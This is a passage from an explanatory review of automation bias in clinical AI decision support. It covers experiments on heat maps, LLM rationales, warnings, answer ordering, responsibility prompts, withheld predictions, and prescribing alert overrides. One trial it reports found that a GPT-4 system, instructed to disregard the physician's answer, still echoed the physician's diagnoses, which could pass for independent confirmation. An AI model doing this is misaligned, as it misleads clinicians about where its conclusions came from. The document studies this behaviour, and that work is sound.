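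Each clinician reviewed nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and made separate judgements about pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease for each patient. The vignettes included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The first two had no AI input and provided a baseline. The next six included AI predictions, some from a standard model and some from a biased one, and the last included advice from a hypothetical colleague.

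One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a heat map from a model that the researchers had trained to predict age but presented as a predictor of pneumonia. The heat map highlighted the patient's collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae, because bone density changes with age. Pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, so the researchers expected clinicians to see that something was wrong.

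Clinicians were right in 73% of the baseline assessments. The table shows their accuracy with each type of model.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Over 1,000 assessments, clinicians using the biased models would have given about 113 fewer correct answers without heat maps, and 91 fewer with them, than they would have with no AI. The difference between those two losses was not statistically significant, and even if it was real, clinicians with heat maps still did far worse than with no AI. The loss without heat maps came mainly from lower specificity, which means that clinicians made more commission errors by diagnosing conditions the patients did not have.

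Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had thought the heat maps were obvious and was surprised that clinicians still relied on the biased predictions. She has also pointed out that an explanation can help only if the clinician understands what it is meant to communicate. Many participants may have lacked that understanding. AuntMinnieEurope reports that 66.7% of them did not know that AI could be systematically biased according to patients' demographics. A clinician who does not know that a model can pick up a patient's age from an X-ray has little reason to worry when the heat map highlights a collar bone.

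Some clinicians may also have paid little attention to the heat maps. Accuracy figures do not show whether clinicians ignored a heat map or studied it and misread it. In the intensive care simulation by Festor and colleagues, physicians looked at the explanations no more when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

The experiment was an online survey of clinicians who make treatment decisions. They were younger than average, with a median age of 34, and imaging specialists might have understood the heat maps better. But the flaws were far more conspicuous than most real ones would be. A flaw would be harder to notice if the heat map highlighted the correct lung for a bad reason.

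### Heat maps compared with a plain verdict

Other experiments have compared the AI's prediction alone with the prediction plus a heat map. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the prediction.

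Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, found that heat maps could make people less accurate. In their experiment, 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers looked for abnormalities on X-rays of hands and arms. They judged each image first without AI help, then with a heat map, and later with the AI's diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage. The model had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the experiment.

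On examinations with an abnormality, accuracy fell from 66% to 58% after the heat map and rose to 72% after the verdict. When the AI was right, the heat map did not change accuracy, but the verdict raised it from 49% to 63%. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 62% to 59% with the heat map and to 58% with the verdict.

The order of presentation may explain part of this. Participants saw the heat map before the AI's conclusion, so they had to guess which conclusion it was meant to explain. Without AI, they were right 52% of the time on a yes-or-no question, little better than chance, and more than 40% viewed the images on a mobile phone. The experiment is therefore a weak guide to how a heat map would affect a radiographer at a proper workstation, but it does show that people can do worse with a heat map than with no AI feedback.

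### Written rationales and medical students

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (2025), Khanna, Wang and colleagues tested written rationales on 257 medical students in Wuhan. Each student read 15 cases and chose one of five drugs for each, which gave 3,855 decisions. The advice came from GPT-4o, which correctly answered 73.4% of the questions in the bank used as the source of the cases. The students had averaged 61.7% on a preliminary test.

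The students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs before seeing the advice and again afterwards. Accuracy here means the share they gave to the correct drug. The researchers randomly decided whether each student saw explanations. They also varied whether the AI recommended a single drug or gave its top two choices with probabilities.

Explanations raised students' average score from 87.4% to 93.7% when the AI was right, but lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the AI was wrong.

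The effects were larger when the advice contradicted a student's first answer. If the student had favoured the correct drug and the AI recommended another, accuracy after the advice was 35.7% without an explanation and 21.3% with one. If the student had been wrong and the AI was right, accuracy was 74.6% without an explanation and 88.4% with one. Unexplained advice was already very persuasive, and explanations made it more persuasive whether it was right or wrong.

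#### Why explanations worked in both directions

When people explain something they are unsure about, they tend to hesitate and hedge, which warns the listener. Khanna and colleagues argue that a language model writes equally fluent explanations for right and wrong recommendations, because it has only the case to work from and not the correct answer. Readers still take a good explanation as a sign that the recommendation is right. Their model of this can be written in terms of odds:

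odds after advice = odds before advice × weight of the recommendation × exp(λq)

Here q is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and λ is how strongly explanations sway the reader. Suppose a student gives each of the five drugs a 20% chance of being right, so the odds on the recommended drug are 1 to 4. If the AI is right 73% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other drugs, its recommendation should multiply those odds by about 10.8. That raises her confidence in the drug to 73%, which matches the AI's accuracy. If a convincing explanation then doubles the odds, her confidence rises to 84%, although the AI is no more likely to be right.

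The students' answers fit this account. From how much the students changed their answers, Khanna and colleagues calculate that they treated the AI with explanations as if it were 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. Students also overrated the AI without explanations, for which the figures were 83.9% and 75.8%, so explanations added only three or four points. Explanations also made students more certain of their final answers, including when the AI was wrong. In practice, this added certainty could make a doctor less likely to order another test or ask a colleague.

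#### The net effect depends on how often the system is right

Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, an undated version of the same paper, report smaller effects: a gain of 4.3 points when the AI was right and a loss of 4.6 when it was wrong. In either version, the average effect of explanations is:

net effect = share of advice that is right × gain − share that is wrong × loss

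For a system that is right 73% of the time, the undated figures give 0.73 × 4.3 − 0.27 × 4.6, or about 1.9 points. The table compares the two versions and also includes a system that is right half the time.

| Version | Gain when right | Loss when wrong | Net effect, 73% right | Net effect, 50% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undated | 4.3 | 4.6 | +1.9 | −0.15 |
| 2025 | 6.3 | 4.9 | +3.3 | +0.7 |

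The undated version gives a net gain of 3.2 points, which does not follow from its figures. Multiplying the gain by the AI's accuracy produces that number, but only if the loss is not subtracted. The 2025 figures are more consistent, since average accuracy was about 3.3 points higher in the groups with explanations than in the groups without them.

Both versions imply that explanations helped on average in this experiment, despite the emphasis on harm. If the AI were right only half the time, the effect would be close to zero in both. That calculation assumes each explanation would sway students as much as before, but students who saw the AI fail that often might become more suspicious.

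#### Probabilities and selective explanations

Explanations still did harm when students saw probabilities. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered scores by 6.6 points among students who saw probabilities and by 3.1 points among those who saw a single recommendation, and only the larger drop was statistically significant. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities amplified the problem. Yet students who saw probabilities and an explanation still scored 11.6% on these cases, compared with 10.4% for those who saw a single recommendation and no explanation. Probabilities had given students some protection, and explanations removed most of it. Part of the protection may have come from seeing the AI's second choice, which was sometimes the correct drug.

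Another proposal would show explanations only to less competent clinicians, who have more to gain from correction. The researchers estimate that this would improve accuracy by 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 for showing explanations to everyone. However, 4.7 appears to be the average gain among only the less competent half of the students. The other half would gain nothing under this policy, so the average gain across all students would be about 2.4 points, less than 3.3.

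The researchers also consider showing explanations only when the AI is confident. This would do little to filter out its errors, because the AI was right in 74.4% of the cases where it was confident and 73.4% overall.

### Studies in which explanations helped

The clearest benefit for practising physicians comes from an experiment in which every suggested diagnosis was correct. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) reused the chest X-ray cases from their earlier study. The suggestions came with or without an annotation marking the abnormality on the X-ray.

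Annotations improved the average performance of internal and emergency medicine physicians by 5.7%, bringing them roughly level with radiologists. The radiologists improved by 3.4%, which was not statistically significant. They were already doing well, so they had less room to improve, and annotations seemed to help them on the hardest case. The non-radiologists also rated annotated advice slightly higher, but annotations barely changed anyone's confidence.

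These physicians probably benefited because the annotation told them where to look. Someone who reads chest X-rays less often can miss an abnormality even after reading its name, and a mark on the image shows them where it is. This is useful, but it is different from detecting a model's errors. Because all the advice was correct, anything that made physicians follow it more closely would have raised their accuracy, whether or not they checked it. If Khanna and her co-authors had shown their students only correct advice, they too would have found a benefit and no harm.

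*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, a pilot study, has the same limitation because it also used only correct advice. It acknowledges that wrong advice could impair performance and recommends testing different types of error.

Explanations can also do well on measures that have little to do with errors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 118 non-experts each saw one of three kinds of explanation. Those who saw a counterfactual, an altered image that would have led the model to a different verdict, reported better understanding, more trust and more satisfaction than those who saw the other kinds.

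### The cost of checking

A defender of explanations could argue that they help when checking them is easier than solving the case alone, and that many of these experiments used explanations that were hard to check. Suppose a doctor has 20 cases, each of which takes her five minutes without help, and the AI is wrong in two of them. If an explanation lets her verify the advice in 30 seconds, she can check all 20 cases in ten minutes and spend another ten solving the two doubtful ones herself. If verification takes four minutes, checking every case takes 80 minutes, not much less than the 100 she would need without the AI, so she will be tempted to accept the advice unchecked.

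This reply fits several of the results, including Lyell and Coiera's on complex verification. An annotation on a suspected tumour is easy to check because the doctor only has to look at the marked spot. But if the AI reports a normal X-ray, nothing is marked, so the doctor has to search the whole image to confirm the result. Even a good annotation therefore offers little protection against omission errors.

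The written rationales in the medical student experiment were often harder to check than they looked. In one case, a 68-year-old man had high triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, after a heart attack. The AI gave 70% to atorvastatin, which mainly lowers cholesterol, and 30% to fenofibrate, which works particularly well against very high triglycerides. Its explanation repeated the man's laboratory results correctly and compared them with recommended values. The student had to decide which drug should come first, and she could confirm those results in seconds and still not know.

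The heat maps from Jabbour's biased models are harder to reconcile with the reply. It takes only a glance to see that the highlighted areas are bones, yet clinicians did not recover their accuracy. For a check to work, it must be easy, and the clinician must also know what a bad result looks like and what to do about it. A patient over 80 may well have pneumonia even if the model predicted it for a bad reason, so a clinician who rejects the model's reasoning still has to make a difficult diagnosis, and the heat map does not help her make it.

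Written rationales could in principle be much easier to check. A language model could quote the exact lines of the patient's record and the guideline that its recommendation depends on, so the doctor could see whether they support it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 study in radiology, presents verification as one of the main attractions of such explanations, but notes that the effect of different formats on medical decisions is unclear. To test directly whether easier checking helps, researchers would need to give clinicians the same wrong advice with explanations that take different amounts of work to verify, and count how many errors the clinicians catch.

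## Experiments on training, warnings and the order of work

A hospital can try to reduce automation bias without changing the model. It can teach clinicians about AI, show a warning with the advice, make clinicians answer before they see the advice, or hide advice that is likely to be wrong. Researchers have tested versions of all four, nearly always with vignettes.

A remedy for automation bias can prevent errors and still lower accuracy. In the earlier worked example, advice raised a clinician's score from 80 to 88 out of 100 by correcting 12 errors and causing 4. Suppose a warning makes her half as likely to change her answer, whatever the system advises. She then makes only 2 new errors but accepts only 6 corrections, so her score falls from 88 to 84 even though the warning has halved her automation bias. A warning that prevents two errors does more harm than good if it also makes her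 reject more than two corrections. To be useful, a remedy has to make clinicians doubt wrong advice more than correct advice.

### Courses on AI and practice with a system's errors

A general course on AI covers what models can do, why they fail and how to question their output. A doctor who knows that a language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis might check its recommendations more carefully. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign some doctors to the course and then give every doctor in the study the same wrong advice.

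Trials that enroll only AI-trained physicians can show that these physicians still make mistakes, but not whether untrained physicians would make more. All 44 physicians in Qazi's first trial had completed 20 hours of training, and planted errors still lowered their scores. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 participants, also enrolled only physicians who were already trained.

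Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on the capabilities and limits of AI, followed by a practice case with a built-in chatbot. The students ranked possible diagnoses before and after they used the chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26, or 29% of those whose accuracy changed. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than the students with unchanged accuracy did. They seem to have noticed that it had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. Every student attended the lecture, so the results can't show how many errors it prevented, if any.

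Practice on a particular system could teach clinicians where that system fails. They would work through cases with its real outputs, including its failures, and learn after each one whether the output was right. A pathologist could learn, for example, that the model fails on colorectal tissue, which is more specific than a general course's lesson that models can fail on unfamiliar images.

The evidence for such practice is mostly indirect. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, lists feedback on a system's performance among the factors that influenced whether clinicians' trust matched the system's competence. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* suggests that case-based tutorials could improve trust in AI, but did not test them. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, nurses and physicians learned after each of 21 cases whether the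 advice had been right, yet they accepted half of the wrong recommendations. Feedback may need more cases than that to work, and it can teach clinicians when to be suspicious only if the errors follow a pattern.

Training could also backfire by making clinicians suspicious of all AI advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, another scoping review, found that clinicians' existing attitudes to AI influenced whether they accepted its recommendations in 10 of 11 studies. This pattern is more consistent than Gaube's and Vinas's experiments would suggest. If it holds generally, a course that mainly lowers clinicians' opinion of AI would also lead them to reject correct advice more often. The review also found only five studies that measured attitudes, decisions and performance together, so researchers often cannot tell why clinicians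 did better or worse with AI.

### Medical training and wrong suggestions about autism

Clinicians' medical training may matter more than a course on AI. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, using software that underlines sentences in a child's records that seem to match the diagnostic criteria for autism. The software counts the matches and suggests whether the child meets the criteria. The 21 participants ranged from medical students to practising clinicians, and none had formal education in AI. Each decided whether to refer four children for an autism evaluation, two with the software's help and two without.

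| Correct decisions | Medical training not completed | Medical training completed |
|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 13 of 20 | 15 of 22 |
| With a correct suggestion | 11 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| With a wrong suggestion | 0 of 4 | 4 of 6 |

When the suggestions were wrong, the trainees got every case wrong, while the fully trained clinicians got most of them right. The trainees did somewhat better than the trained clinicians when the suggestions were correct. This difference in how the two groups responded was statistically significant, but it depends on only ten decisions made with wrong suggestions, all concerning two children.

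The researchers had also accidentally left a sentence in one of those children's records saying that the child had autism. The software suggested otherwise, and four of the six participants who saw that suggestion gave the wrong answer. Three of the six who read the same record without the software also got it wrong, so the suggestion explains at most some of those four errors.

The breast-imaging simulation with residents showed an effect in the same direction. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents with more training had lower odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). If less experienced residents matched the wrong suggestion half the time, residents with more training would do so about 8% of the time. That study was also small, with 20 residents, and its authors call for larger studies to validate the effect.

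Based on their results, Leroy and colleagues recommend AI literacy training. But medical training distinguished the participants who resisted wrong suggestions, and a hospital cannot provide that quickly. Having a senior clinician review trainees' decisions would be a more direct response, though it would take up the senior clinician's time.

### A benchmark score and a traffic light

A warning can give clinicians information about the specific recommendation they are considering. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings with 72 AI-trained physicians. Each physician diagnosed six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The design partly matched that of Qazi's first trial, but here both groups received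 the errors and only one received warnings about them.

The warning showed physicians ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions, to remind them that it makes mistakes. It also showed a numerical rating of the specific recommendation, with a red, orange or green light. Physicians who saw the warning scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

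In the trial plan registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings to set the colour of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If the benchmark accuracy is 85%, for example, ratings of 98, 98 and 60 average just over 85, so the light is orange even though one model's confidence is much lower than the others'.

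The planned raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 also produced the recommendations, so only the first two, which come from other companies, would provide outside ratings.

#### When the raters share an error

Averaging helps most when models make different mistakes. If three models each miss one wrong recommendation in five, independently of one another, all three will miss the same one only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all miss the same recommendations, that figure is 20%, and the second and third models add nothing. Real models probably fall somewhere in between. For example, all three might have learned an outdated drug dose from similar text and could then give it the top score. The physician would see a green light next to the wrong dose and have more reason to accept it than if she had seen no light.

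The trial probably made shared errors less likely than they would be in practice. The researchers introduced the flaws deliberately, so the raters were checking recommendations they might not have found convincing in the first place. When a model makes its own mistake, the gap in knowledge that caused it may also keep the model from noticing it, and other models may have the same gap.

#### False alarms and the source of the gain

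The 7.6-point gain is an average across correct and flawed recommendations. If it came entirely from the three flawed ones, the gain on those cases would be about 15 points. If the warnings also made physicians reject some correct advice, the gain on the flawed cases would have to be even larger. The trial cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the light because the two appeared together.

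Half of the recommendations were wrong, which made a red light unusually informative. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. If half of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, 50 of the 450 red lights will be false alarms. If only 100 are wrong, 90 of the 170 red lights will be false alarms. Physicians who learn this may start to ignore red lights, and those who don't may reject many correct recommendations.

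A coloured light takes almost no time to read, which is an advantage over most other remedies. But the light is also automated advice, and a physician who rejects a recommendation because the light is red may have examined the case no more closely than one who accepts it because the light is green. The warning may therefore have improved decisions partly by giving physicians something better to defer to.

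### Answering before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function interrupts a person's quick judgement so that they think more carefully. The idea came from fields such as medicine and aviation, and examples include checklists and pausing to reconsider a diagnosis. Decision support software might hide its advice until the clinician has answered, or prompt her to explain why the advice could be wrong.

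*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulation by chatbots, summarises research in which cognitive forcing reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did. It also cites a study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence (n = 373) in which three kinds of forcing failed, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the interruption most. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), users often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. Clinicians who must fill in a box before seeing the advice may type anything to reach it.

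#### A trial of the two orders

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders directly. Seventy US physicians worked through up to six vignettes in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. Of these, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources, pasted their answers into the system and then decided whether to revise them. For both groups, the system could summarise where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, and critique each diagnosis.

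| | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

The physicians in the second group scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis. The overall difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

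This result does not show that seeing the AI's answer first is safer. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, and the AI scored about 87% on its own, better than the physicians did without it. Under those conditions, anything that moves physicians toward the AI's answers will tend to raise their scores, even if it also makes them more likely to accept its errors. Among physicians who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they consulted the AI, so answering first did not prevent all harmful changes. A trial that randomly assigned physicians to either order and gave both groups some wrong advice would settle the question.

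The physicians also influenced the AI. In 58 cases, Everett and colleagues checked whether the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of the cases where the AI had received the physician's answer, compared with 3% of those where it had not, even though the AI had been instructed to disregard that answer in its own analysis. A physician who saw her diagnoses repeated might have taken this as independent confirmation, when her answer had partly shaped the AI's list. Software could avoid this problem by generating the AI's analysis before the physician submits hers and hiding it until then.

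#### Time and rejected corrections

The difference in time, 57 seconds per case, was also not statistically significant. Six physicians in the answer-first group had sometimes departed from the instructions, for example by pasting in a vignette without their own answers. After the researchers excluded them, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant. At that rate, a physician who used the system for 20 patients a day would spend an extra half hour on it. Clinicians might accept that for difficult diagnoses but not for every routine prescription.

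Clinicians may also become reluctant to change their minds once they have answered. The dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues always answered before seeing the AI's advice, and they accepted only a tenth of its corrections. Their accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points on images with correct advice and fell by about 7 on images with wrong advice. Committing to an answer may have made them reluctant to accept corrections, but no group of dermatologists saw the advice first, so they might have been just as reluctant in that order.

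The order may also affect how others judge a doctor after a missed diagnosis, which researchers have studied with mock jurors.

### Telling physicians who is responsible

Another proposal is to remind physicians that they are accountable for the decision. In a 2026 trial, *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu randomly assigned licensed physicians in China to four groups and analysed the results of 96, 24 per group. Each physician diagnosed ten vignettes adapted from the national licensing examination, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could then revise any diagnosis that differed from it.

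Three groups read a statement about how responsibility was divided between clinicians and the developers of the AI, and later saw prompts that reinforced it. One statement assigned full responsibility to the physician and another divided it equally. In the third group, which Liu and Wu call "dynamic responsibility", prompts about responsibility appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group received no statement or prompts.

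| Group | Final diagnoses correct |
|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% |
| Prompt at disagreement | 71.7% |

The prompt at disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points over the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Making physicians fully responsible had almost no effect. Accuracy appeared to drop with equal responsibility, but the drop was not statistically significant. It would fit the idea that people take less care when they share responsibility, though Liu and Wu offer this only as a possible explanation because they did not measure how responsible the physicians felt.

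Physicians may have improved by accepting more of GPT-5.2's corrections rather than by resisting its errors. Those who received the prompt at disagreement changed their diagnoses more often than the control group, and Liu and Wu do not report how often GPT-5.2 was wrong. If it was usually right, as seems likely on examination questions, the prompt may have worked mainly by reducing underreliance. But physicians in the equal-responsibility group also changed their answers more often, and they had the lowest accuracy. The two groups must have differed in which answers they changed or in what they changed them to, and the averages do not show why.

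The study's confidence results are harder to accept. Liu and Wu report that, in the group prompted at disagreement, the average gap between physicians' confidence and their correctness was only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a right diagnosis counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If they calculated the gap for each case, these physicians must have been almost certain of every correct diagnosis and had almost no confidence in their wrong ones, which made up 28% of the total. The gap could instead be between averages across several cases, but that would be weaker evidence of whether physicians recognised their mistakes.

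A prompt that appears only when the physician and the AI disagree also cannot catch an error they share. In the trial, physicians whose diagnosis matched the AI's went straight to the next case. In the worked example with 100 cases, the clinician and the system disagree in 24, and the system is right in 17 of those. A prompt that makes the clinician defend her original answer would therefore usually be unhelpful. A better prompt would ask her to compare the evidence for both answers. Liu and Wu also warn that physicians may stop paying attention to such prompts if they see them often.

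### Withholding predictions that may be wrong

If wrong advice influences clinicians too easily, the simplest remedy might be not to show it. In selective prediction, the software withholds any output it classifies as unreliable and prompts the clinician to decide alone. Developers usually estimate the benefit by assuming that clinicians then perform as well as they would have without AI.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The vignettes described patients whose acute respiratory failure had the same three possible causes as in the team's earlier heat-map experiment. Each cause had its own treatment, so clinicians made three treatment decisions per patient.

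Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of those six, the model had made at least one prediction that the researchers classed as potentially harmful. One group of clinicians saw all the model's predictions. For the other group, the software replaced the potentially harmful ones with a message that the model deferred to the clinician. Clinicians in that group first had to confirm they understood that the message did not mean the patient was free of the condition.

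The table gives results for the conditions with potentially harmful predictions.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatment back to about the level without AI. But clinicians still missed 42% of needed treatments, almost the same as when they saw the wrong predictions and significantly more than the 31% they missed without AI. Accuracy was 5 points higher than with the predictions shown, but the researchers didn't test this difference because they compared each group only with the baseline without AI.

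Suppose a patient has both heart failure and pneumonia. The model correctly rates heart failure as likely but would wrongly rate pneumonia as unlikely, so the software withholds the pneumonia rating. The doctor treats the heart failure and gives no antibiotics. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that she may have read the missing rating as a sign that pneumonia was unlikely, or that the visible rating may have made heart failure come to mind more easily. They point out that undertreating such a patient may be more dangerous than overtreating, so an improvement in overall accuracy could conceal greater harm to patients.

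Part of the rise in missed treatments may instead be due to the order of the cases. Those without AI always came first, so clinicians might have become tired or less inclined to treat by the time they reached those with AI. This could have affected both groups, but it would not explain why unneeded treatments increased only when clinicians saw the wrong predictions.

When predictions were withheld, clinicians who had used decision support before missed needed treatments only 2 percentage points more often than they did without AI. The increase was 13 points for clinicians who had never used decision support. Experience may have taught the first group what a missing prediction means, which would support training people on the specific system. But that group was also older and included a larger share of physicians, and the researchers did not test whether the difference between the two increases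 was statistically significant.

The software in the experiment was much better at identifying wrong predictions than a real system would be. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to withhold every incorrect prediction. They also withheld some correct ones, which made up about 11% of the predictions withheld. A hospital doesn't have the correct diagnoses in advance, so its software would have to rely on something like the model's own confidence. In the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, GPT-4o was barely more accurate when it was confident than overall, so a rule based on its confidence would have done little to separate wrong recommendations from correct ones.

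## What clinicians do with decision support in routine care

Hospital software often records what clinicians do with its alerts. When a doctor orders a drug, for example, she may see a warning that it interacts with another drug the patient takes. She can change the order, or override the alert and go ahead. In most published logs of prescribing alerts, doctors override more alerts than they accept.

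### Alert overrides in prescribing

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found alert override rates between 46% and 96%. Studies of single hospitals report similar rates. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a teaching hospital where, between 2019 and 2021, prescribers overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts.

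Clinicians override some kinds of alert less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about patients whose genes affect how they break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 such alerts between 2020 and 2024. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken this type of painkiller before and, judging by the study's counts, only about 4% when the patient had not. Previous use doesn't prove that the drug is safe for the patient, but it may reasonably affect the doctor's decision.

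A high override rate is harmful only if the alerts deserved attention. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. For drug interactions, the range was 0% to 95%. Experts within each study usually agreed closely, so much of this spread probably comes from differences in the hospitals' alerts and the studies' standards. An override could count as appropriate because the doctor had said she would monitor the patient, which was among the most common reasons. In those cases, the judgment depended partly on whether the experts could confirm that she did.

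At the teaching hospital, pharmacists recommended a change after only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. Half of the alerts there were for the same combination of two types of blood thinner. The software checked for interactions over too long a period, so it could flag a patient who was simply switching from one drug to the other.

*Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025) examined alerts at a German university hospital. The software produced 1,799 alerts for 160 patients, and pharmacists checked 647 of them, including all those marked severe. They found the content correct in 535 alerts, but only 105, or 16% of those checked, were also relevant to the patient. For example, the software correctly warned that candesartan and spironolactone can together raise potassium, but the warning had little relevance for a patient whose potassium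 was normal. The paper also gives a figure of 5.8%, calculated by dividing the 105 relevant alerts by all 1,799, which treats the 1,152 unchecked alerts as irrelevant.

Suppose 16 of every 100 alerts are important and doctors override 88. If all 12 alerts they accept are important, they dismiss 4 important ones. If they accept only unimportant alerts, they dismiss all 16 important ones. The override rate is 88% either way, so it is a poor measure of how well doctors choose which alerts to accept.

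Some overrides are clearly dangerous. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides from US primary care between 2009 and 2011, and its reviewers judged 158 of them inappropriate. The drug combinations in these cases put patients at risk of problems such as very low blood pressure and heart damage. The reviewers sampled the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so the proportion may have been lower among other prescribers.

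Studies like these can detect underreliance because experts review the advice that doctors rejected. Experts rarely review the advice that doctors accepted, so the studies cannot show how often that advice was wrong. The studies also tend to miss problems that triggered no alert. In the German hospital, 158 of the pharmacists' 244 interventions did not come from an alert. A doctor who relied on the software to find medication problems could have made omission errors by missing the problems behind those 158 interventions.

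### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue means that clinicians pay less attention to alerts after seeing too many unhelpful ones. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system whose software interrupted hospital staff 53,106 times a month, taking about 71 hours of their time. The average was just under five seconds per alert, which is long enough to dismiss a familiar warning but not to check a patient's record. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding alerts can become a habit, leading clinicians to dismiss the occasional one that could prevent harm.

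*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* summarises research by Ancker and colleagues in which clinicians paid less attention to each alert when a visit produced more of them. It is hard to show that the number of alerts caused this, because patients who trigger many alerts often take many drugs and have complicated illnesses, so their doctors may have had better reasons to override. To isolate fatigue, a hospital could randomly vary the number of low-value alerts doctors see and count how many important ones they dismiss.

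Clinicians sometimes override alerts for reasons other than fatigue or disagreement. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 283 of those overrides, the clinician chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", a sensible response to one high reading. The alert may also be faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant for staff admitting patients to hospital that also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened the record. For such reasons, *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends that managers also track response times, reasons for overriding and what happens to patients afterwards.

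### Why accepted advice is harder to judge

Researchers who run experiments know the correct decision and usually the doctor's answer before seeing the advice, but routine records seldom contain either. If a doctor starts antibiotics after a sepsis alert and the patient, a woman on a surgical ward, recovers, she may have had an infection that the drugs cured, or inflammation that would have settled without them. Even if later tests rule out infection, the doctor might have prescribed antibiotics for her fever without the alert. When no alert appears, the log may not contain an event to investigate.

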